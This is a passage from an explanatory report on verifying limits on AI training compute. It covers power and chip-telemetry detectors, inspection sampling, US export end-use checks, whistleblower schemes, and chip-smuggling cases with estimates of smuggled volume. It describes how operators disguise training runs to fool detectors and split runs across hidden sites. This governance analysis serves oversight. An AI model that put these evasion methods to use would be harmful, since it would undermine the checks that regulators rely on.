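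Even a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would be too high if the verifier acted on every flag, because a day has 288 such periods and an honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's results into one verdict, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, the combined test raised three false alarms, close to the two expected at that rate.

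They then simulated an operator who knew exactly how the detector worked and tried to disguise the training. The tracker still detected training in at least 95% of recordings in 43 of the 46 settings in their main comparison. The strongest disguise they found, a variant they tested separately, hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the combined test caught 87% of those runs within a day. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so the test would not have flagged them however long it ran.

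An 87% chance of detection would deter gains of up to about 6.7 times the penalty under the condition described earlier. Kimpson and colleagues also found that the disguise increased the compute needed to train a small language model to the same quality by 93%. With that increase, a 96-day run would take about 185 days on the same chips. They don't know whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model. They also cite measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp on a real H200, in which four other disguises reduced the chip's training speed by 28% to 69%.

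A regular pulse can come from loads other than AI training. Kimpson and colleagues tested their detection methods on simulated recordings of five other loads, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, regularly timed inference requests and an oscillation in power-control hardware. The methods labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. Such errors could cause repeated false alarms for honest operators and let dishonest ones claim that a training signal came from a harmless program. A verifier could reduce the problem by recording each building's normal signals beforehand.

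The pulse also doesn't show whether a run is above the legal limit, which matters if the operator is allowed to do some training. Some data centres may install equipment that smooths their demand to protect the grid, which could remove the pulse. The verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips.

### Recognising training from chip readings

Readings from the chips themselves give more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. The readings are sampled once a second, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip or expose the model or its training data.

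The researchers tested the classifier by making 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, using up to eight chips at a time. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that the researchers had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

On runs it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. That false-alarm rate is a problem if forbidden training is rare. If one job in a thousand were forbidden training and the rest were inference or other non-training work, only about 3% of flags would be correct. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before flagging a job, but would then miss more training.

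Rahman and Tajdari also ran a five-round contest in which they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Detection varied widely between disguises.

| Round | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining, disguise still new to the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
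| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows how the classifier works | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier detected every disguise that it had seen in training. The last column is a better guide to real use because it shows how well the classifier recognised disguises that it had not seen in training. By the fourth round, it caught nearly all of these. It did much worse in the fifth, when the evader could study its inner workings. A verifier therefore has a good reason to keep its classifier secret, but secrecy would make it harder for an honest company to challenge a false alarm.

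Training on several chips was especially hard to disguise, partly because traffic between the chips gives more clues. This is encouraging, since large training runs need thousands of chips. But the largest test used only eight, and nobody has shown that the same detection rates hold for a full data centre.

The rates also apply only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company can trust readings from machines it controls, even when a customer rents them. It could use the classifier to identify the training jobs that Seferis and Fist want cloud companies to report. But an operator who owns the chips could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari would therefore require tamper-resistant hardware, signed readings and protected monitoring software, none of which they built or tested.

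A verifier's own power meter avoids this problem because the operator doesn't control it. It gives less detail than the chip readings, and the evidence for it comes from simulations. With both, the verifier could check the chip readings against an independent measurement. If the chip readings showed light inference work while the building's power draw pulsed strongly once a second, the mismatch would need an explanation.

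### Choosing where to inspect and testing declarations

Physical signals are most useful when another monitoring tool has already raised suspicion. Suppose a registry can't account for 3,000 H100s sold to a company in Malaysia. At about 1.6 kW each, including cooling, they would need nearly 5 MW if they all ran at one site. A site that size is probably too small for satellites to identify, but it would be a large new load for a utility. If the utility found 40 new steady loads of about that size, the verifier could use building permits and known industrial projects to rule out most, then inspect the rest.

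The list of larger candidate sites is already short. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power on this scale, but most are easy to identify.

Electricity records can reveal a large site that satellite images miss, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the two kinds of evidence independent for this reason. But small sites are harder to find by either method, so an evader who divides a run among many of them can cause both methods to fail together.

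The same signals can show whether a declaration is physically possible. Parshall suggests comparing the electricity entering a declared site with the power measured inside it. If 60 MW enters and the declared chips and their cooling account for only 45 MW, the other 15 MW could be running more than 9,000 undeclared H100s. Satellite images can also help check dates. If an operator says that 20,000 chips have been answering queries at a new site since January, but an image from March shows a building without a roof, the chips must have been somewhere else.

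## Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

A gap in a registry or an unusual electrical load can point to a building, but someone usually has to go inside to see what is there. Each visit takes staff time and travel, and in CSET's simulations, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than reply timing did. How much inspections add therefore depends heavily on how well the verifier chooses sites.

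### Kinds of inspection

| Kind | What prompts it | Main use | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | A schedule the operator knows | Keeping the chip inventory up to date | The operator can prepare |
| Random | A lottery among sites or dates | Deterring violations at sites nobody suspects | Most visits find nothing |
| Short-notice | Any reason, with hours of warning instead of weeks | Arriving before the operator can move chips | Needs guaranteed access and a team on standby |
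| Challenge | A specific suspicion | Following up a flag from another tool | The suspected party may refuse or delay |
| Continuous presence | Inspectors stay at the site | Watching how the operator uses the chips | Expensive, and possible only at known sites |

These kinds of inspection overlap, since a random inspection can also come at short notice. For data centres, Wasil and colleagues suggest periodic visits, continuous monitoring, and challenge inspections like those chemical weapons inspectors can make at short notice.

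Warning time matters more for some violations than for others. To remove 3,000 chips, an operator would have to disconnect and carry out 375 eight-chip servers, and a day may not be long enough. But an operator can stop a forbidden training run and start a harmless one in minutes. Short notice therefore helps inspectors count chips, but not find out what the chips were doing last month. For that, they need records the operator can't alter, or other inspectors who were on site at the time.

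Some checks can start before a site opens. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms. Tamper-evident cameras could then monitor the site between visits.

### What inspectors would do at a data centre

Inspectors would probably begin by counting the chips and comparing their identities with the registry. Reading the labels is not enough. In a smuggling case over servers with AI chips, the Justice Department alleges that the defendants shipped the real servers to China and then staged thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's compliance team. According to Gizmodo, prosecutors say the replicas were also meant to mislead US inspectors, and surveillance cameras recorded someone using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. An inspector could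 detect such replicas by switching a server on and having its chips sign a random number with their secret keys, which a replica can't do.

Inspectors would next look for changes since the last visit. A broken seal on a server rack would show that someone had opened it, and marks on a chip might show tampering. They would also trace the cables. Chips that train one model need fast connections to each other, so a dense network joining 5,000 chips would be suspicious if the operator had described them as separate machines for small customers. A thick bundle of cables running through a wall might lead to an undeclared room.

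Inspectors would compare the operator's logs with the declaration and with their own power readings. If the logs show 8,000 chips idle over a weekend and the meter shows the building at full load, either the logs or the meter is wrong. Wasil and colleagues also propose that inspectors examine the records of large training runs and check that the chips ran only licensed code. They warn that operators could falsify the logs, and such detailed checks would probably need chips that keep their own trustworthy logs.

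A company may fear that inspectors will steal its models or code. Inspectors could accept limited access, enough to rule out a forbidden training run but not to see exactly what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues mention a more extreme option, in which volunteer auditors work in physical isolation so that they can't pass on what they learn.

Video tours are cheaper than visits, but Avellar warns that an operator could stage them or generate false footage with AI. Avellar recommends saving on-site inspections for high-risk exports and using location checks to decide when a video tour or a visit is needed.

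### How many visits are enough

Inspectors can't check everything, so they need to know how large a sample to take. Suppose that *d* of *N* candidate sites hide something, and that inspectors visit *k* sites at random, without going back to any of them. They reach a particular hidden site with probability *k/N*, so it escapes with probability 1 − *k/N*. The chance that all *d* sites escape is about (1 − *k/N*)^*d*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must equal 0.05, which gives

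k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/d))

When the number of hidden sites, *d*, is large, the number of visits needed is close to 3*N/d*, where *N* is the number of candidate sites.

Inspectors can check the chips inside a building by testing a random sample. If an operator has replaced 400 of its 40,000 declared chips with replicas, testing about 300 chips gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one replica.

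Parshall applies the rule to a training run of 10^26 FLOP that an evader has split into groups of 16 H100s. Each group draws power through the meter of one of the roughly 235,000 American businesses that use enough electricity to mask it. The evader needs 131 such sites to finish within two years. The rule gives about 5,300 visits over that period, or 2,650 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections a year made by OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency.

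The number is low because inspectors need to find only one of the 131 sites. Finding one would show that someone was breaking the rule, though the other sites could keep running until investigators traced them. The discovery might also come late, since at a steady rate of visits the chance of having found a site is about 53% after six months and 78% after a year. Parshall chose a two-year limit because a run started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake a longer one.

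The site count assumes that the evader trains with 8-bit numbers. If it used 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed, it would need about twice as many sites, and inspectors could make about half as many visits.

Smaller runs are much harder to find. The table gives Parshall's estimates of the visits needed each year for a 95% chance of detection within two years.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Hidden 16-chip sites | Visits a year if none misses | Visits a year if half miss | Visits a year if the size of the sites is unknown |
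| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many sites as one of 10^26, so inspectors have to make about nine times as many visits and inspect a fifth of all possible hosts. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the proposed limits, would need only two sites. The formula then gives about 91,000 visits a year, three times as many as OSHA makes. Random inspections are therefore a realistic way to find large hidden runs but not small ones.

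The figures in the last column are higher because inspectors who don't know whether to look for 16 chips or 2,048 have to divide their visits between small and large hosts. Both this column and the third are calculated as if a visit to the right place always succeeds.

A visit can fail even at the right address. The evader might switch off the servers, move them before the inspectors arrive, or disguise them as ordinary office equipment, or the inspectors might overlook them. If only half of the visits to hidden sites succeed, inspectors usually need twice as many visits. Parshall has no measured success rate, so the analysis tries several values.

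Doubling the number of visits isn't enough when a run uses very few sites. A single site with 2,048 chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in two years. Few American businesses could hide such a site, so 329 visits a year would be enough if none failed. If half failed, inspectors would have to go through the list of businesses several times, making 1,525 visits a year. Even that may be too few, because an inspector will probably miss a hidden room that an earlier inspector missed. Parshall points out that no number of visits would find a perfectly hidden site.

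### How other tools reduce the number of visits

The number of visits is proportional to the number of candidates, so a tool that correctly rules out half of the candidates also halves the visits. In Parshall's case, electricity records account for most of the reduction. If inspectors had to choose at random from all 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, they would need about 67,000 visits a year instead of 2,650.

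Supply-chain intelligence could shorten the list much further. Suppose investigators learn that one trading company supplied all the servers for the run and that its delivery records contain 2,000 addresses. If the 131 sites are among them, about 45 visits would give the same 95% chance of finding one.

The tool would save almost no visits if it wrongly cleared half of the hidden sites along with half of the innocent businesses. Parshall's main estimate assumes that electricity records reveal every site that uses more than a fifth as much power as its host. The simple meter check described earlier misses some of these sites, and allowing for these misses would require 1.9 times as many visits. If half of the visits to hidden sites also failed, inspectors would need about 10,000 visits a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is still only a third of OSHA's workload.

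Rules on equipment can also help by forcing the evader to use more sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the memory as well as the number of chips in an unregistered group. Less memory means a smaller model, which needs more computation to reach the same quality. An evader who kept to that limit would need 298 sites for the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP run, and inspectors would need only 1,172 visits a year.

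### End-use checks on American exports

The closest thing to a chip inspectorate today is the end-use check programme at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An American official visits a foreign buyer to see whether an exported product is where it should be and whether the buyer is using it as agreed. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 54 before granting a licence and 1,786 after shipment. The total covers every kind of controlled product, so the number of checks on AI chips must be smaller.

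Export control officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told Congress in July in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. Kessler also asked for its enforcement unit to grow from 299 positions to 669 because its resources were "spread too thin". If those 25 officials had made all the embassy-based checks, each would have made about 65 checks in the year. At that pace, Parshall's 2,650 visits would take about 41 inspectors, though searching a factory for hidden servers probably takes longer than confirming a delivery.

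The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) explains how a check works. A specialist searches shipping, licensing and intelligence records for risky exports, then notifies the foreign government or the company. An officer arranges the visit, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or the officer couldn't find the company.

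The auditors counted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS argues that the checks are effective because nearly 20% did not receive a favourable rating. That share suggests that its specialists can pick out suspicious shipments, but it doesn't show how many diversions they missed. A favourable rating is also weaker evidence when the buyer knew about the visit in advance, as the dummy servers suggest.

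BIS could choose its targets better. The eight specialists who selected the checks searched millions of records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One looked at shipments from the past year, while another went back five years. Most didn't know about or use the agency's own guidelines for prioritizing checks. Specialists who can't separate risky shipments from harmless ones have the same problem as an inspector choosing among 5.9 million buildings.

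The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment checks for 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or one for every 14,600 exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its authority or carry little risk, so its coverage of sensitive goods is certainly higher than this ratio. More seriously, 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the agency's system, and officers had never carried out 23 of them, which managers learned only from the audit.

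Even completed checks don't deter anyone if the agency ignores the results. Of the 38 unfavourable checks related to Russia and Belarus, seven had not led to a preliminary investigation. Specialists are supposed to put companies with unverified checks on a watch list within days, so that the agency examines their next licence applications more closely. In one case they took nearly two years to add the company, and in 15 cases they never did.

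BIS agreed to write clearer procedures and to supervise the checks more closely. It refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush. Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that BIS also has no long-term plan for how many staff it needs, although its funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. More officers would help, but the audits suggest that better targeting and follow-up matter at least as much.

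### People who might talk

An insider who names a building can reduce the list of candidate buildings from 235,000 to one. Insiders may do this deliberately, as whistleblowers, or reveal something by accident in an interview. Both become more likely as more people know about the violation.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers on three models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287, Meta's Llama 3 had 529 and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 1,254. These lists probably leave out many other people who could notice a violation, such as construction workers, technicians and suppliers' staff.

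If each insider independently has the same small chance of reporting a violation, the formula for independent layers gives the chance that at least one will report it. The table uses two invented reporting rates.

| People who know | Chance of a report if each has a 1% chance | Chance of a report if each has a 0.1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 287, as for GPT-4 | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254, as for Gemini | Over 99% | 71% |

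A large project is hard to keep secret if the people involved are even slightly willing to talk. But an evader can reduce the risk by involving fewer people and choosing loyal ones. If only 50 people know and each has a 0.1% chance of talking, the chance that anyone talks is about 5%.

Baker and colleagues expect a determined violator to use a small group of vetted employees and keep them under surveillance. Insiders' decisions about whether to talk also aren't independent, because a government that threatens to imprison anyone who talks lowers everyone's willingness at once. Many employees might also stay silent out of patriotism, or because they don't know that the work breaks a rule.

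Hiding compute from other monitoring tools tends to involve more people. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs hands-on work from a technician about once a year, so 131 sites would occupy at least one or two people full time. Electricians, internet providers and the host businesses' own staff might also notice the servers. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites couldn't see. Few companies know how to build one, and any of their employees could report it.

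Automation helps evaders, because a project that uses AI systems as engineers needs fewer human engineers, who could expose it. It would probably still need some people, including managers and those who build and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train these AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

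### Protecting and rewarding insiders

An engineer may know that a group of chips is training a model without knowing that the company has declared that those chips run a chatbot service. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they can recognise a false one. Employees could report anonymously and be paid for doing so. Wasil and colleagues would add legal support, job protection and cooperation between countries to protect people who report across borders. They take the idea of rewards from the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties.

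These measures don't help an employee who can't reach the verifier, and a government could monitor phones and stop people from travelling. Both groups of researchers therefore suggest regular face-to-face meetings between employees and the verifier's staff. If inspectors meet many employees in private, it is also harder for the employer to work out who talked. But the meetings depend on the employer's or the government's cooperation, and a state could keep the people who know about a secret project away from the inspectors.

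Inspectors can learn something from interviews even when employees don't want to help. They might ask several technicians separately when a hall opened and what its chips were doing in March, then compare the answers with the logs. People who have agreed on a false story may not have prepared for every detail. To protect trade secrets, the verifier and the company could agree beforehand on a narrow range of questions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

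Rewards may also attract false reports from people who want money or hold a grudge. If a false report names a building, the verifier can check it with one inspection, which is little work compared with thousands of random visits. An accusation about how a company uses its declared chips takes longer to settle because inspectors have to examine logs and question staff.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would, among other things, place evaluators inside frontier AI companies. This would be similar to continuous presence. Evaluators working alongside engineers might notice a training run missing from the company's declaration, and employees with concerns would have someone nearby to tell. Evaluators would be less likely to learn of a site the company had concealed from most of its staff,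 and they couldn't detect a run by a smuggling ring or a foreign government that had never let them in.

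## What chip-smuggling cases show about detection

Smuggling of AI chips into China provides the closest thing to field data on compute monitoring. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips past companies and agencies, and investigators have caught some of the smugglers. The smugglers broke rules about where chips may go, so the cases show how people find diverted hardware but not how they would find concealed training.

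### Five cases

The largest case involves about $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be using them itself, but many went on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

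The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors announced that they had also charged a Chinese businessman (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). He allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

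In a smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, which draws on court documents, reports more than 7,000 chips. Epoch AI, relying on the plea deal, counts only 1,776 that probably reached China.

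Two other prosecutions are at the charging stage. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company for allegedly sending more than $300 million of servers to China through other countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people, according to the department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Epoch AI lists 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for that case.

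Journalists have found schemes too. In mid-2024, reporters at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, according to congressional testimony by Gregory Allen of CSIS. Each network gave them evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

| Case | Scale | Period | Earliest known warning | Checks it got past | Legal status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
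| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought | About October 2023 to 2025 | Manufacturer's compliance staff | Manufacturer's sales approvals and, allegedly, its audits | One guilty plea, three others charged |
| Hao Global | $160 million, including failed attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | Seizure of a misdescribed shipment | Supplier's customer checks and bank transfers | Owner and company pleaded guilty, two others charged |
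| Californian technology company | Over $300 million | Unclear | Unclear | Export paperwork | Owner charged |
| Florida group | 400 A100s | 2023 to 2025 | Unclear | Export checks on goods for Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged |
| Eight networks | Over $100 million each | Active by mid-2024 | Journalists' interviews | Sellers' checks | Known from journalism |

Only three rows have a known first warning, each from a different kind of source, and these are only the earliest warnings that are public. Prosecutors have good reason not to reveal how an investigation began, particularly if it started with an informant or an intelligence agency. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that BIS draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and its own end-use checks. Any of these could have started the cases marked "unclear".

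The table clearly shows that charges come late. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors brought the first charges about two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began. The table is weaker evidence that detection comes late, because officials may know about a scheme long before they announce it. Epoch AI notes a long gap between a BIS hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer and the indictment. In the Hao Global investigation, BIS seized a shipment in February 2025, four months after the scheme began, but the exports and attempted exports continued for another three months.

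The cases also show investigators combining several kinds of evidence. In the Hao Global investigation, they had false shipping information, bank transfers from China and an undercover agent's account of workers in a New Jersey warehouse putting a fake company's labels on Nvidia chips. A defendant would have trouble explaining away both the transfers, which show who paid, and the agent's account of what happened to the goods.

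### Checks with the same weak point

Super Micro's compliance staff held shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer and started audits as its orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants worked to remove the holds and undermine the audits. One of them allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers.

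The replica servers described earlier were allegedly in place for a company audit in August 2025, and some of them reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection that December. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* also reports an allegation that a company auditor who should have been at the site was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for.

The sales had to pass internal approval, a review of the buyer's data-centre space, company audits and a government inspection. If the charges are true, a small group of people tampered with the evidence for all four. That would be the shared failure described earlier, and another audit of the same warehouse would have added little.

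Electricity records would have been harder to fake. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. Even at the 1.6 kW per chip assumed earlier for an H100 and its share of the building's power use, they would need nearly 130 MW to run. Super Micro could have asked the buyer's utility to confirm a supply of that size, though the buyer might have said that most of the servers were still in storage.

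The use of replicas should not have been a complete surprise. In December 2024, eight months before the company audit, an investigation by The Information found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment (quoted in Allen).

Hao Global's smuggling should have been easier to detect. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that the company had been inactive for almost ten years when it began buying restricted chips, and that it operated from a vacant office with a fake address. According to court documents described by The Wire China, another company wired it $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 2,400 chips. The supplier could have checked the address, and a bank could have noticed the matching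 payments. Either would have had reason to ask questions, and the two facts together would have been hard to explain.

### How quickly the chips can disappear

The $510 million of servers that allegedly left for China in April and May 2025 made up about a fifth of the Super Micro total. If they had the average mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for the whole case, they contained about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. If connected, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 100 days.

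The company audit came about three months after the last of those shipments, the Commerce Department's inspection after about seven months, and the charges after ten. Nobody has alleged that these chips were used to train a single model. But if an evader had used them that way, the training run could have been nearly finished by the audit and over long before the inspection.

### Trackers in shipments

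Investigators can sometimes follow a shipment directly. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips they considered likely to be diverted (relayed in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*). Reuters could not establish how often the authorities did this or which agencies took part.

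Trackers show where goods actually went, which documents often can't. But officials must first choose a shipment and get a warrant or the company's consent, so trackers mostly confirm suspicions that came from other sources. The location checks in the Chip Security Act, by contrast, could cover every exported chip. The Justice Department's main announcements of the Super Micro and Hao Global cases don't mention trackers, so the public record doesn't show how well trackers work.

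### Nvidia's account

Nvidia designs most of the chips in these cases, and its public position has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes and that buyers monitor themselves carefully (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). If the charges in the Super Micro case are right, servers worth $510 million were leaving for China around the time he spoke.

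In August 2025, after the report about trackers, Nvidia said it didn't install secret tracking devices in its products. It later called the diversion claims about Megaspeed "debunked".

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling and has created the post of chief compliance officer.

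Senators from both parties were sceptical. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). After the new indictment five days later, Nvidia said it was cooperating with law enforcement (Combs, 2026, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*).

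A chip designer's statement that it has seen no diversion, such as Huang's in 2025, is weak evidence, because the designer's records may not follow a chip past the first buyer. Caro cites Nvidia's filings for fiscal year 2025, in which customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue ($23.7 billion), but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. Billing records therefore could not have shown where the chips were, though the gap is not evidence of smuggling.

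### Estimates of the total

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. This is probably Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips. The 660,000 H100-equivalents given earlier are the same estimate, and that number is larger because many of the chips were faster than an H100.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had already made an estimate for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The table gives the three medians as Epoch AI reports them, with 90% ranges in brackets.

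| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller might exaggerate, or two sellers might advertise the same chips. So CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024.

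For the resale part of its estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds chips that never pass through a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

The other part, based on alleged diversions, has a median of 530,000. The allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate in April 2026, but the December indictment links them, so the list might count some chips twice. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increases it to allow for undetected schemes.

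The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. Suppose the known cases really brought 150,000 H100-equivalents to China. The total smuggled would be about 190,000 if those cases were 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they were 25%, and 1.5 million if they were 10%. Epoch AI uses almost the same range of detection rates, with a median of 25%, and estimates that between 180,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were diverted.

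Epoch AI assumed the 25% detection rate, partly because studies suggest rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Because the estimated total of smuggled chips depends on this assumption, it would be circular to calculate a detection rate by dividing the known chips by that total. The rate also includes schemes that are discovered late. Epoch AI expects it to be fairly high because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments, though those chips have already gone.

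The three published estimates are similar but not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or their stock, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

### Estimating missed schemes from overlapping lists

Overlapping lists offer a way to estimate the number of undetected schemes without assuming a detection rate. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If two sources search for smuggling schemes independently, the estimated total is

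N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of schemes that each source finds and m is the number that both find.

Suppose journalists find 12 schemes and prosecutors find 10, with 6 on both lists. Prosecutors have then found half of the schemes that journalists found. If they have also found half of all schemes, there are 20 in total (12 × 10 / 6). The two lists contain 16 different schemes, so an estimated 4 remain undetected.

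The estimate is too low if one source follows the other. Suppose there are 30 schemes, journalists find 12, and prosecutors working independently find 10, of which 4 are also on the journalists' list. The formula correctly gives 30. Now suppose the prosecutors also open cases on 4 more of the journalists' schemes after reading their reports. The prosecutors' list grows to 14 and the overlap to 8, so the estimate falls to 21. The two lists together still contain the same 18 schemes, but the estimated number of undetected schemes has fallen from 12 to 3.

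Reporters write about indictments, and investigators read the news. Both are also more likely to notice large or careless smuggling schemes, which increases the overlap between the cases they find even if they never share information.

Other errors push the estimate up. Reporters who interview dealers in China and prosecutors who investigate American exporters may see different parts of the same scheme without realising it. Epoch AI can't tell, for example, how many of the smuggled chips that the Financial Times described in 2025 also appear in the Super Micro case. A missed match makes the overlap look too small and the total too large. With lists this short, one missed match can noticeably change the estimate. If the overlap in the first example were 5 instead of 6, the estimate would rise from 20 to 24.

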